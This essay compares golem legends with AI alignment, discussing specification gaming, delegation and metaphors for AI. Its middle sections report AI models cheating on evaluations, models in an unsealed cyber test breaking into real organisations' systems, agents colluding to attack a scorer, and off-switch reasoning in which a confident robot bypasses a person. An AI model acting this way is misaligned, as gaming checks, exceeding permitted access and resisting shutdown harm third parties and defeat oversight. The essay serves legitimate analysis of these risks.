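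Even if making a golem were clearly permitted, that wouldn't make it admirable. Sherwin calls human beings God's partners in creation, but Rubin, in The New Atlantis, traces the phrase to a passage about judges. In that passage, a judge who gives a completely true judgment, even if he sits for only an hour, is *as if* he had become God's partner. In the Bible, God also rests, judges and shows mercy, so people could imitate him without inventing anything. An engineer who refused to release a dangerous product might be following God's example better than one who built it.

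If the medieval mystics wanted only an experience, as Scholem thought, their example also does little to justify selling golems. A company that sold them would have to justify them by what they did for people. The calf that two rabbis made each week is a partial exception, since they ate it. But they made it only for themselves, whereas a factory that made millions of calves might put farmers out of business.

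Jeremiah's rule, to study the art but not practise it, seems a good alternative but is hard to follow, because Jeremiah himself learned of the danger only by making a man. Similarly, AI researchers often can't find out what a new kind of system will do without building one. A workable version of his rule might let them build a system for study and then destroy it, roughly as Jeremiah did without planning to, or at least keep it away from the public.

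One weak step in the argument against making golems is the prediction that people will stop honouring God once other people can create as he does. Doctors have helped to create children in laboratories since 1978, and their patients don't worship them. The prediction may be more accurate for AI, because people ask chatbots for the advice and comfort that believers have traditionally sought from God.

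### AI as a creature and as an idol

Stephen Spector, a retired professor of English, takes the comparison between God and AI developers further than most. In a 2026 Jewish Journal article, he says people have made AI from sand "in OUR image", and that it may become cleverer than they intended, as Adam and Eve did. In Genesis, God first responds with edicts and punishments, then drowns nearly everyone. Later he instead puts Abraham's descendants through experiences that teach them empathy and honesty. Spector asks whether developers can do anything equivalent for a machine, since they have no miracles or divine rewards to offer. He would still try training first, because the "Noah Option" of destroying the models and starting again could be economically disastrous.

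Spector adds that after God finishes creating on the sixth day, he spends the rest of the Bible dealing with what he has made. Defenders of *imitatio Dei* tend to leave this out. A developer who takes God as a model should expect a similar commitment, and it may be difficult, since even God, with far more power than any company, found his creatures hard to manage.

Other writers are more worried about users. Jewish Insider's *As AI reshapes society, Jewish leaders grapple with what comes next*, from 2026, quotes Rabbi Mordechai Lightstone, who runs a group for Jews in the technology industry. He warns that people who ascribe emotions, consciousness and a soul to AI risk turning "a sophisticated instrument into an idol". In Israel National News' *Today's AI is a seductive, paradoxical danger*, a retired social worker goes further and considers it idolatry to turn to a chatbot for companionship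 or to use one as a partner in prayer. He compares this with bowing to a wheat idol in the hope of a good harvest, though he uses AI all the time himself to look things up.

He defines idolatry as ascribing human attributes of relationship to an inanimate object. This is too broad, because it would make a child who comforts a doll an idolater. Idolatry usually means worship, and people believe their neighbours have souls without worshipping them. Someone could also think a chatbot has no feelings and still obey it in everything. If a machine did turn out to be conscious, it would be correct to say so, but praying to it would still be wrong on Jewish principles.

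The charge of idolatry is more convincing when it is about authority. Jewish Insider asks what value God has for people when AI seems to know everything. It reports that Rabbi Netanel Wiederblank of Yeshiva University criticised an app that uses AI to help people study Torah, and said that AI shouldn't resolve rabbinic debates. A student who lets a chatbot settle such a debate gives it a role that his tradition reserves for people who answer to God, even if he doesn't think the chatbot has a soul.

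Jeremiah's golem had a slightly different fear. He expected people to worship his makers rather than him. This fits AI companies rather well. Alex Pascal, a former adviser to President Biden on AI policy, complains in the same article that a "very, very select few people" design and deploy the technology for everyone else. A person who takes moral questions to a chatbot relies on those people's choices about how to train it, much as the customers in the parable took their business to the two new architects.

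## What the golem story explains about alignment

People who already run AI systems can learn more from the stories about golems that go wrong than from the argument over whether to make one. In these stories, the golem follows an order too literally, it grows after its maker has come to rely on it, or its maker forgets a routine task. All three problems have counterparts in the AI systems of 2025 and 2026, though the recent evidence fits some better than others.

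### Counting buckets

In the tale of the flood, a fairly late addition to the legend, the golem goes on fetching water after the household has enough. Suppose the household has an empty barrel that holds ten buckets, and the golem earns a point for each bucket it brings. Each of the first ten buckets is worth 1 to the household. Every bucket after that spills and does damage worth 5. If *b* is the number of buckets:

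golem's score = *b*

household's benefit = min(*b*, 10) − 5 × max(0, *b* − 10)

The first term of the benefit counts the buckets that fit in the barrel, and the second counts the ones that spill.

| Buckets | Golem's score | Household's benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 14 | 14 | −10 |

The golem's score in the table is highest at fourteen buckets, which leaves the household worse off than it would have been with no water.

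Up to the tenth bucket, the score and the benefit are equal. A household that tested the golem with five or nine buckets would find nothing wrong with the measure. A weak golem that tired after eight buckets could work under the same order for years without an accident. That same order becomes dangerous only when a stronger golem takes over. This is a serious difficulty for alignment, because developers keep replacing weaker systems with stronger ones.

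The household could try scoring min(*b*, 10) instead. But then fourteen buckets earn the same 10 points as ten, so the golem neither gains nor loses by continuing. The score has to fall after the tenth bucket to make the golem stop. The household also has to know how much room is left in the barrel, which may be only four buckets after a rainy night. A human servant would check the barrel without being told, but a servant that followed orders as literally as the magic Wiener describes would not.

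### A model that cheats on its tests

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, met a similar problem in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It wanted to estimate the model's "50% time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a test of over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day.

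METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies that the task disallows, rather than solving the task as intended. In one task the model found out about hidden tests that would check its work, and in another it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had run with the same basic software. METR's estimate of the model's ability depended on how it counted these attempts.

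| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model attempts four tasks that each take a person sixteen hours. It solves one honestly, cheats on two and fails the last. Its success rate is 25 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 75 per cent if it counts as success, and 50 per cent if the tester excludes those attempts. So the model's time horizon could be below sixteen hours, above it or exactly sixteen. METR uses tasks of many lengths in its calculation, but it had few informative results for the longest ones, and excluding the attempts that involved cheating removed several of those. METR didn't consider any of its three estimates a robust measurement.

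This is specification gaming, since the model raised its score without doing the work the score was supposed to measure. OpenAI also acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in its report on GPT-5.6, quoted by R&D World.

The flood only partly matches what GPT-5.6 Sol did. The golem in that story does carry water, but it carries too much. The model was more like a golem that adds marks to the tally without going to the river. Some of what METR counted as cheating also broke the rules of the task, which a literal-minded servant would have obeyed, so the model was not taking its instructions literally.

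The way companies train such models is a likelier explanation. In reinforcement learning, a program rewards answers that pass a check, and a model trained this way may learn to pass checks by whatever means work. The scoring rule from its training, which its users never see, would then be the "order" it follows most faithfully. METR didn't trace the cause, and it thinks the wording of prompts and tasks also affects how often a model cheats, so training may not fully explain the cheating.

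METR found it reassuring that the cheating was fairly obvious and that OpenAI had caught and reported related misbehaviour in its own use of the model. In the golem story, the household can likewise see the water on the floor. METR would worry more about a later model that seemed to misbehave much less, because it might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change any of its conclusions.

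### The golem that keeps growing

Elijah of Chelm's golem was useful while it was small, and by the time it frightened him he could no longer stop it safely. Public Discourse (2026) calls its growth "an eerie parallel with contemporary artificial intelligence systems." One measure of AI's growth is the time horizon of the leading models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original chart showed the horizon doubling every four months, or growing eightfold in a year.

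In the oldest printed version of the story, the golem grows a little every day. If it grows by the same amount each day and takes eight months to reach half the size its master can handle, he has another eight months to act. If it doubles in size every four months, he has only four months left from that halfway point. Anyone who waits until an AI system is half as capable as it would need to be to pose a danger may therefore have less time than the legend suggests. However, a time horizon doesn't measure danger directly, so no one can use it to find the halfway point.

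METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of their length. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a plausible systematic error could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis did not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the doubling time could be wrong as well.

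Naam makes the more basic objection, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. He cites data from inside OpenAI and Google which, he says, show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work, with much slower growth between June and October 2026, than the charts predict. METR's newer tests partly support him. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So AI systems have grown unevenly, unlike a golem that simply gets bigger. Elijah could also see how tall his golem was, but the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

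A golem also grows by itself, whereas the weights of a language model stay the same after release unless its developer changes them. The growth in METR's charts comes from companies training new models. Elijah's mistake was to wait while his golem grew, but an AI company has to keep spending money and making decisions for the danger to increase, so it is more responsible for the growth than Elijah was.

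This difference may be shrinking. Anthropic let METR study its internal data for about eleven weeks and interview its staff for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main result, that scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Human researchers still controlled the work and used the models mainly as assistants, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. This is like a golem that helps to knead the clay for a larger golem while the rabbi still decides whether to make it.

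The estimate is hard for outsiders to check. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. The Indian Express reports that employees who used the most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. That figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and it is far higher than the doubling in the benchmarks. The employees may have overestimated the help, or much of the extra work may not have led to better models, at least not yet.

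The story of Chelm doesn't explain why Elijah let the golem keep growing. Anthropic's reasons are easier to identify. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow down during the same weeks that METR was studying the company, which was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei may well have meant it, but unlike Elijah, he had competitors and investors to think about.

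### The forgotten routine

The Prague golem ran wild because Rabbi Loew skipped his Friday routine. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed a similar lapse. To test how well its Claude models could attack computer systems, Anthropic had given them fictional targets in an environment that was supposed to be sealed. The instructions said the models had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that built the tests, the models were in fact connected to the internet, and they gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

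Nobody at either company intended this, and ordinary precautions might have prevented it. Anthropic lists some of them, such as checking every connection before the tests and monitoring the logs during them. It had also switched off the safeguards it builds into its released products, to find out what the models could do without them. This left no second layer of protection when the ordinary precautions were accidentally missed, just as the rabbi had no backup for his Friday routine.

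The rabbi finds out about his mistake within minutes, because the golem is smashing up the neighbourhood, but a lapse like Anthropic's can go unnoticed for months unless someone looks for it. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, and Anthropic discovered them only in late July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. The review missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found in August. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

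The lapse is also only part of the explanation. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because it thought the models had believed they were in a simulation. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* summarizes this view: "The environment lied to the model by accident, and the model believed it." By then, however, Anthropic had come to doubt that the models believed it. In its September assessment, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they wrote. It found that they had been reckless in pursuing the task and had shown "biased reasoning", meaning that they explained away evidence that the internet was real.

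The best reason to accept this change of mind is that models behaved differently after the same kind of mistake. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, assumed it was part of the exercise, and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 noted signs that it was on the real internet but explained them away. An unreleased research model stopped when it realised its target was real. However, when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the same test, it usually continued.

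The three incidents involved different tasks and can't be compared fairly, so Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case and tested several models in it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in roughly 30 per cent. The models always wrote first that they thought the environment was simulated. This time they were right, so the figures may not carry over to real systems. But the gap is large enough to suggest that a model's character matters as well as its makers' care.

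Anthropic still thinks none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been properly sealed off. The forgotten routine explains how the harm became possible, but not why some models were more prone to cause it. The legend offers no way to separate these two factors, because Rabbi Loew has only one golem and forgets only once.

### Old habits of delegation

The forgotten routine fits Radanliev's argument in *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* (*Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He thinks many of the ethical problems people blame on AI come from a much older habit of giving authority to something that acts for us and then losing track of who answers for it. For each of several artificial servants, including Talos, the bronze giant who guarded Crete in Greek myth, he asks what authority people gave it, how they could interrupt it, and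 where it failed.

In the version Radanliev prefers, the golem has authority to protect the community, the rabbi can interrupt it by removing the paper, and things go wrong when he forgets to. The rabbi is responsible for any damage. Radanliev calls this an "ethical precedent" for AI, which is too strong. A precedent is normally a real case that somebody had to decide, but storytellers invented both this accident and the person to blame for it. The golem's role as protector is also one of the newest parts of the legend. Elsewhere Radanliev describes such myths more modestly as "culturally encoded thought experiments".

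He is more persuasive when he points out that the golem has one maker, while an AI system has engineers, people who prepare data, executives, buyers, regulators and users. With so many people involved, it can be unclear who is responsible. Anthropic's lapse involved two organisations, each of which could have checked the connection. Anthropic wrote that it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible, which is sensible when responsibility is spread this widely.

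Radanliev also distinguishes between who is responsible and whether anyone can hold them to it. He thinks competition between companies and countries, openly released models and uneven national laws make enforcement difficult but don't transfer the blame to the machine. Mühlhoff (2026), in *New open-access article*, distinguishes between degrees of delegation and warns that some uses of language models threaten to become "moral abdication". The household with the barrel could have the golem carry the water but still decide how much is enough. If it delegates that decision too, it may not find out that the golem has judged badly until the barrel has overflowed.

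It is harder to accept Radanliev's claim that the risk comes from displaced human responsibility rather than from the machine's autonomy, because Anthropic's models differed in how they responded to the same kind of human error. People trained the models, so he could call their recklessness a human failure too, but that would be true of any fault in any machine and doesn't help to explain this one. Anthropic looked in its training for a root cause of the biased reasoning and couldn't find a single one, so its engineers can accept full responsibility for Mythos 5 and still not know what to change.

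### Would a plain statement do as well?

A sceptic might say that the golem explains nothing here, because "a system can score well on a measure and still defeat its purpose" is short, true and clear without the legend. The formula for the buckets makes the point precisely, and real cases can illustrate it. Spinellis's *Barings, Boeing, and Bots* uses the collapse of Barings Bank in 1995. Nick Leeson controlled both the bank's trading and the office that processed the trades, and it was unclear who was supposed to supervise him, so he could hide his losses until they ruined the bank. Unlike a legend, this case is evidence that careless delegation can end in disaster.

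The sceptic is right about evidence, and an engineer designing a test should work from the formula. But the formula leaves out the order in which things happen. In the story, the golem does exactly what the household wants for ten buckets, and someone has to be at the barrel when it brings the eleventh. A reader who pictures this may ask who should be watching and how that person will know when to step in. The Sabbath story similarly raises the question of whose job the Friday routine is and what happens if he forgets. That question would have been a good one to ask about Anthropic's tests, and the definition of specification gaming doesn't suggest it.

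The Barings collapse also has a sequence of events and a missing supervisor, and it really happened. But Leeson knew he was deceiving people, so readers can easily treat the case as a story about a dishonest man. The golem has no motives to blame, so if the house floods, the fault must be in the order or the supervision, which are the parts a developer can most easily improve.

Knowing a story doesn't mean people will think of it when they need it. In a 1980 experiment, the psychologists Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak gave people a military story and then a medical puzzle that could be solved with the same idea. Most didn't use the story until someone hinted that it might help. An engineer who has known about the golem since childhood may likewise set up a test without thinking of the rabbi's Friday routine, so a line on a checklist would be more reliable.

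A good story can also lead people to stop investigating too early. The Sabbath tale gives a forgetful master as the cause, which leaves little reason to look for another. Anthropic's first diagnosis also gave a cause that left little reason to look further. The company learned that the diagnosis was incomplete by reexamining the transcripts and rerunning the models with the evidence changed.

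## Where the golem story misleads about AI

A story can also mislead people by suggesting that a machine has features it lacks. The golem obeys words that somebody wrote, can't speak, doesn't expect its maker to stop it, and works alone. Current AI systems can differ on all of these points, so a developer who prepares for a golem may leave out precautions that an AI system needs.

### Training instead of an inscription

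A rabbi who writes *emet* on a golem's forehead knows what he has written and where it is. Developers write instructions for language models too, for instance to tell a chatbot how to treat customers. But the model's ability to follow these instructions, and its habits in situations they don't cover, come from training. First, a program goes through a vast amount of text and adjusts the model's weights to make each actual next word a little more probable. Later it adjusts them to favour answers that people or automatic checks have scored highly. If the people scoring prefer polite answers, the model becomes polite, although nobody has written "be polite" anywhere in it. An engineer could not remove this habit the way the rabbi can erase a letter, because it depends on a great many weights that also do other things.

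taz's *Künstliche Intelligenz außer Kontrolle* ("Artificial Intelligence out of Control"), an August 2026 essay by two scholars at Zeppelin University in Germany, argues that language models have overturned the picture of AI as a machine that carries out fixed orders. Two well-known thought experiments rely on that picture. One is the machine that turns everything into paperclips. The other is "Roko's Basilisk", an AI with orders to work for the good of humanity, which tortures people who knew about it and didn't help it. A language model instead imitates human habits and inclinations, so the essay recommends asking what kind of character it is acquiring. Its best evidence is that models made to break one simple norm start behaving maliciously in other areas as well, like a cartoon villain. This would be very odd in a golem, since changing one of its orders should change only what that order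 covers.

The essay then proposes a "Golem dilemma". A golem grows with each task until the rabbi can't reach the words that animate it. By then it has finished the tasks he gave it, so his old commands don't cover what it does next. The dilemma is how he could have made it virtuous beforehand.

The essay dismisses fixed targets too quickly. Developers still write the scoring rules they use in training, and GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating suggests that models can learn to exploit them. Good habits are also harder to check than written orders such as Dorfl's chem, which Carrot could read in Pratchett's novel.

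### Speech

Rabbi Zeira recognised Rava's man as artificial because he didn't answer. An answer doesn't prove that the speaker is human, although until recently it was safe to assume so outside fiction such as Lem's. Chatbots now answer fluently, and people still disagree about whether they understand anything.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth, quoted in a 2026 essay in the magazine Prospect, thinks people who associate consciousness with language will tend to see consciousness where it doesn't exist. On the other side, the computer scientist Stuart Russell says people also predict the next word when they speak, and Geoffrey Hinton suspects that today's AI is already conscious. According to Prospect, very few cognitive scientists agree with Hinton.

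Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, goes further than Seth by claiming that a language model has no concept of truth, because it performs the same operation when it produces a fact and when it makes one up. The premise is fair, but the conclusion doesn't follow. A student uses memory in the same way whether she recalls a date correctly or gets it wrong, and in either case she may know what truth is. To find out whether a model has anything similar, researchers would have to look at how it represents true and false statements internally.

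In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) deny that chatbots answer questions. If they are right, a chatbot only appears to pass Zeira's test. But Zeira could judge the man only by his response, and most chatbot users are in the same position, so they can no longer use the test to tell what they are talking to.

The golem's silence also made it safer, because it couldn't flatter its master, talk a guard into opening a gate or make plans with another golem.

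### A golem that expects to be stopped

Erasing the letter works because the golem doesn't anticipate it. In Grimm's version, the golem bends down to take off its master's boots without suspecting that he wants to reach its forehead. A machine that can plan might anticipate being shut down and resist. It could do so without fearing death since, as Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Likewise, the golem that earns a point for every bucket of water would have a reason to protect its inscription, because it can't earn points once it is a heap of clay.

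Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a machine would let someone switch it off. In their game, a robot wants whatever is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. It has an action in mind and can do one of three things:

- act at once, bypassing the person;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
- defer, by telling the person what it plans and letting her either allow it or press the off switch.

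Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −20. The person knows which it is. She will allow the action if it is good and press the switch if it is bad, so the average values are:

acting = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

switching off = 0

deferring = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot does best by deferring, because the person's decision gives it information it lacks. If it were certain that the action was worth +10, it would gain nothing by deferring, since either choice would give 10.

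But people make mistakes. If the person chooses wrongly one time in five, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth less.

| Robot's belief about the action | Act at once | Defer to someone who never errs | Defer to someone who errs one time in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of +10, 40% of −20 | −2 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 95% chance of +10, 5% of −20 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 7.4 |
| Certain of +10 | 10 | 10 | 8 |

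The first robot should still defer, but the other two would do better, by their own estimates, to ignore the person. People would sometimes want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But a robot that is wrongly certain will ignore an adult the same way.

The calculation also assumes that the person has a reason for her choice. If she tossed a coin, deferring would be worth half of −2, which is −1, and the first robot would prefer to switch itself off. *The Off-Switch Game* uses particular mathematical forms for the robot's uncertainty and the person's mistakes. A follow-up, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), calls these forms typically unrealistic and works out what the robot would do for any pattern of uncertainty or mistakes.

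A more basic difficulty is that the robot already wants what is best for the person, which is most of what alignment is meant to achieve. The game describes how such a robot would behave, but not how to train a language model to be like it. The closest golem is the man made by Jeremiah and his son, who tells his makers how to destroy him. But that golem understands a danger his makers don't, whereas in the game the person has the better information.

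A program can also run as many copies, so there may be no single one to stop, as there was with the golem. A company can stop the copies on its own computers, but once it has published a model's weights, anyone who has downloaded them can run the model elsewhere. Even a model that always defers would then defer to whoever was running it, who might not want to stop it.

### Hundreds of agents and many makers

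Most golem stories have one golem, made by a pious scholar. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 involved hundreds of AI agents and a company with many employees. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers 7 to 13 July, when OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to join the attack.

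Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. According to METR, they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. METR checked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that could be traced to that agent.

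Someone who watched a single golem might never see behaviour like this. Suppose one agent in 5,000 would think of setting up a message board. A rabbi with one golem would almost certainly never find out, but a company that launched 20,000 agents should expect about four boards, and the other agents would only have to find one. The real rate is unknown, but METR reports that agents had set up another board about five hours before the main one.

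The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, but METR says that it disclosed any important cuts. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in a short summary with the same title that most of the activity came from an unreleased internal model and that the agents under investigation only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. This isn't very reassuring, because they did a great deal of damage to the test without needing to deceive anyone.

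No one in this case clearly corresponds to the rabbi, either. The test's designers had included impossible tasks by accident, and OpenAI had given the agents a shared tool that didn't keep its users apart. Nobody told an agent to attack Hugging Face. Sinha objects to news reports that describe the incident with terms like "rogue agency", and Bender and Inie warn that such language hides the people who build and use a system. The golem story is better in this respect, since it usually blames the maker.

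### Machine gods and inherited stories

The political scientist Henry Farrell thinks metaphors largely determine what people argue about when they discuss AI. In his newsletter, Programmable Mutter, he complains about the growing talk of "machine gods". "Abstractions necessarily throw information away," he writes, and this one leaves people asking only whether the god will save or destroy them.

He gives an example from mathematics. After OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote of accepting "the coming machine god". The mathematician Nestor Guillen, who had written most of his essay before the announcement, argued that mathematicians should take communal pride in such results. Aaronson's metaphor leads people to ask what the machine will do next, while Guillen's view also leads them to ask about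 credit and what mathematicians are for.

Farrell has a further reason for his doubts. He says the alignment problem is most obviously worrying if three things are true: greater-than-human intelligence is possible, high intelligence requires strong intentions of its own, and current designs lead to it. He considers the first extremely likely and the other two very unlikely. With invented figures of 95, 10 and 10 per cent, and treating the three as independent, the chance that all are true is:

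0.95 × 0.10 × 0.10 ≈ 1%

But the second condition isn't necessary. Even if intelligence can exist without intentions, companies can still build systems that pursue goals, because such systems are useful. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get a passing score, and they did harm without being anything like gods. Farrell admits that he may be wrong and that he has a stake in the argument, since he promotes a rival view of AI as a "social and cultural technology". He wants more ways of talking about AI, with his own as one among them.

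*Shoggoths amongst us* (Farrell, 2023) compares language models with creatures from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi, quoted in DeLong's *Þe Music to þe Zombie Dance of Human Society Changes Its Key*, describe shoggoths as "artificial servants that rebelled against their creators", which makes them similar to the modern golem. But Farrell and Shalizi argue that people have lived among such monsters for centuries, in the form of markets, bureaucracies and even electoral democracy.

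Prospect blames inherited stories more than any single metaphor. It traces the fear of artificial beings from *Frankenstein* through Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872) to Čapek's *R.U.R.*, and argues that the AI industry has exploited this history to set the terms of debate. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy, warns in the article against building regulations around "a future fantasy" while losing sight of who has power now. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, similarly says that scientists who talk about thinking machines benefit from their audiences' familiarity with science fiction.

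The origin of a fear doesn't determine whether it is justified. Wiener's argument about learning machines doesn't depend on "The Monkey's Paw". Stilgoe's point about attention is more persuasive, because a legislature has limited time. But some rules may address both present and future dangers. A requirement to report serious incidents, for example, would apply to the Hugging Face attack and to any worse incident.

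### Experiments on wording

If metaphors shape the debate about AI, changing them should change what people think. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested a related claim, that describing AI in human terms distorts opinion. They analysed responses from 815 people in the United States, who answered questions about AI before and after reading several pages of articles. Some read about language models and others about recommendation systems, which suggest films or products. For each topic, half the readers got human-like wording and half got a plainer version. The human-like version said that nobody fully understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plainer one referred only to "the mechanisms behind them".

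The researchers compared how much each group's answers changed:

effect of wording = change after human-like text − change after plain text

They measured 13 outcomes, including whom people blamed for harm and whether they feared losing control of AI. With both subjects combined, the evidence favoured little or no effect on 12 outcomes and was inconclusive on the 13th, whether AI would become as good as human teachers.

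A fifth group of 97 people read articles about severe dangers from AI, and they did come to think less well of AI's effect on society. The Bayes factor was about 147,000, meaning their answers were that many times more probable if opinions had shifted than if they hadn't. They also lost confidence in safety testing, with a Bayes factor of about 37. That result is less certain than it looks, because the questions about testing were different before and after the reading and always came in the same order.

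Hou and colleagues note that small effects could add up over years of exposure. Still, their result is a reason to be less confident than Bender and Inie are that human-like language promotes misplaced trust. Bender, Inie and two colleagues had also found no overall effect on trust in an earlier experiment, though their results suggested that the effect might depend on the product and the wording.

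The wording of a proposal can matter. *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (2020) reports that people's support for machine rights changed with how the researchers introduced them. Certain rights won more support when they were stated indirectly, such as by saying that no one should be able to "turn off or kill AI programs", while explicit statements that robots should have a right produced conflicting reactions.

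Another approach is to ask people for their own metaphors, as *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) did. This can show how people see AI, but not whether the metaphor shaped their opinion. Someone may call AI a thief because she already feared for her job.

None of these studies tested the golem. Hou and colleagues changed phrases while keeping the content the same, but a golem story adds a plot in which something goes wrong. Its effect on readers may therefore be closer to that of the alarming articles. Researchers could test this by giving several groups the same account of an AI accident, adding a golem for one group and Frankenstein's creature for another, and asking everyone who was to blame and what should happen next.

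### Every description selects something

Plain descriptions leave things out too, which is the best reply to the complaint about metaphors. Sinha's description of a language model as a "probabilistic text-prediction engine" is useful to remember when a chatbot invents a court case, but it wouldn't lead anyone to expect hundreds of agents to divide work among themselves.

| Description of AI | What it helps people notice | What it tends to leave out |
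|---|---|---|
| Golem | The maker's duty to supervise and stop it | Training, speech, copies, cooperation |
| Machine god | Possible extreme power | Ordinary uses, companies, laws |
| Text predictor | Why fluent answers can be false | What agents do with tools |
| Social technology | Institutions and the people whose work it draws on | Goals that an agent pursues by itself |
| Character to educate (taz) | Habits that spread from one area to another | Written scoring rules |

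Some descriptions are still worse than others, because they are false or because they hide something people need to know. The golem can be a harmful metaphor for a regulator deciding whether a company may publish a model's weights. The story suggests that the maker can always find the golem, but a company can't recall every copy of weights it has published.

Dauber, writing in Sapir, calls the golem "something we can think with", but it may suit some questions better than others. It is useful for asking who should have been watching OpenAI's test. Bureaucracy, one of Farrell's older monsters, might better explain why agents with different tasks ended up working together on the same attack. The agents handed out assignments, passed work down to others and sometimes put the group's project ahead of their own.
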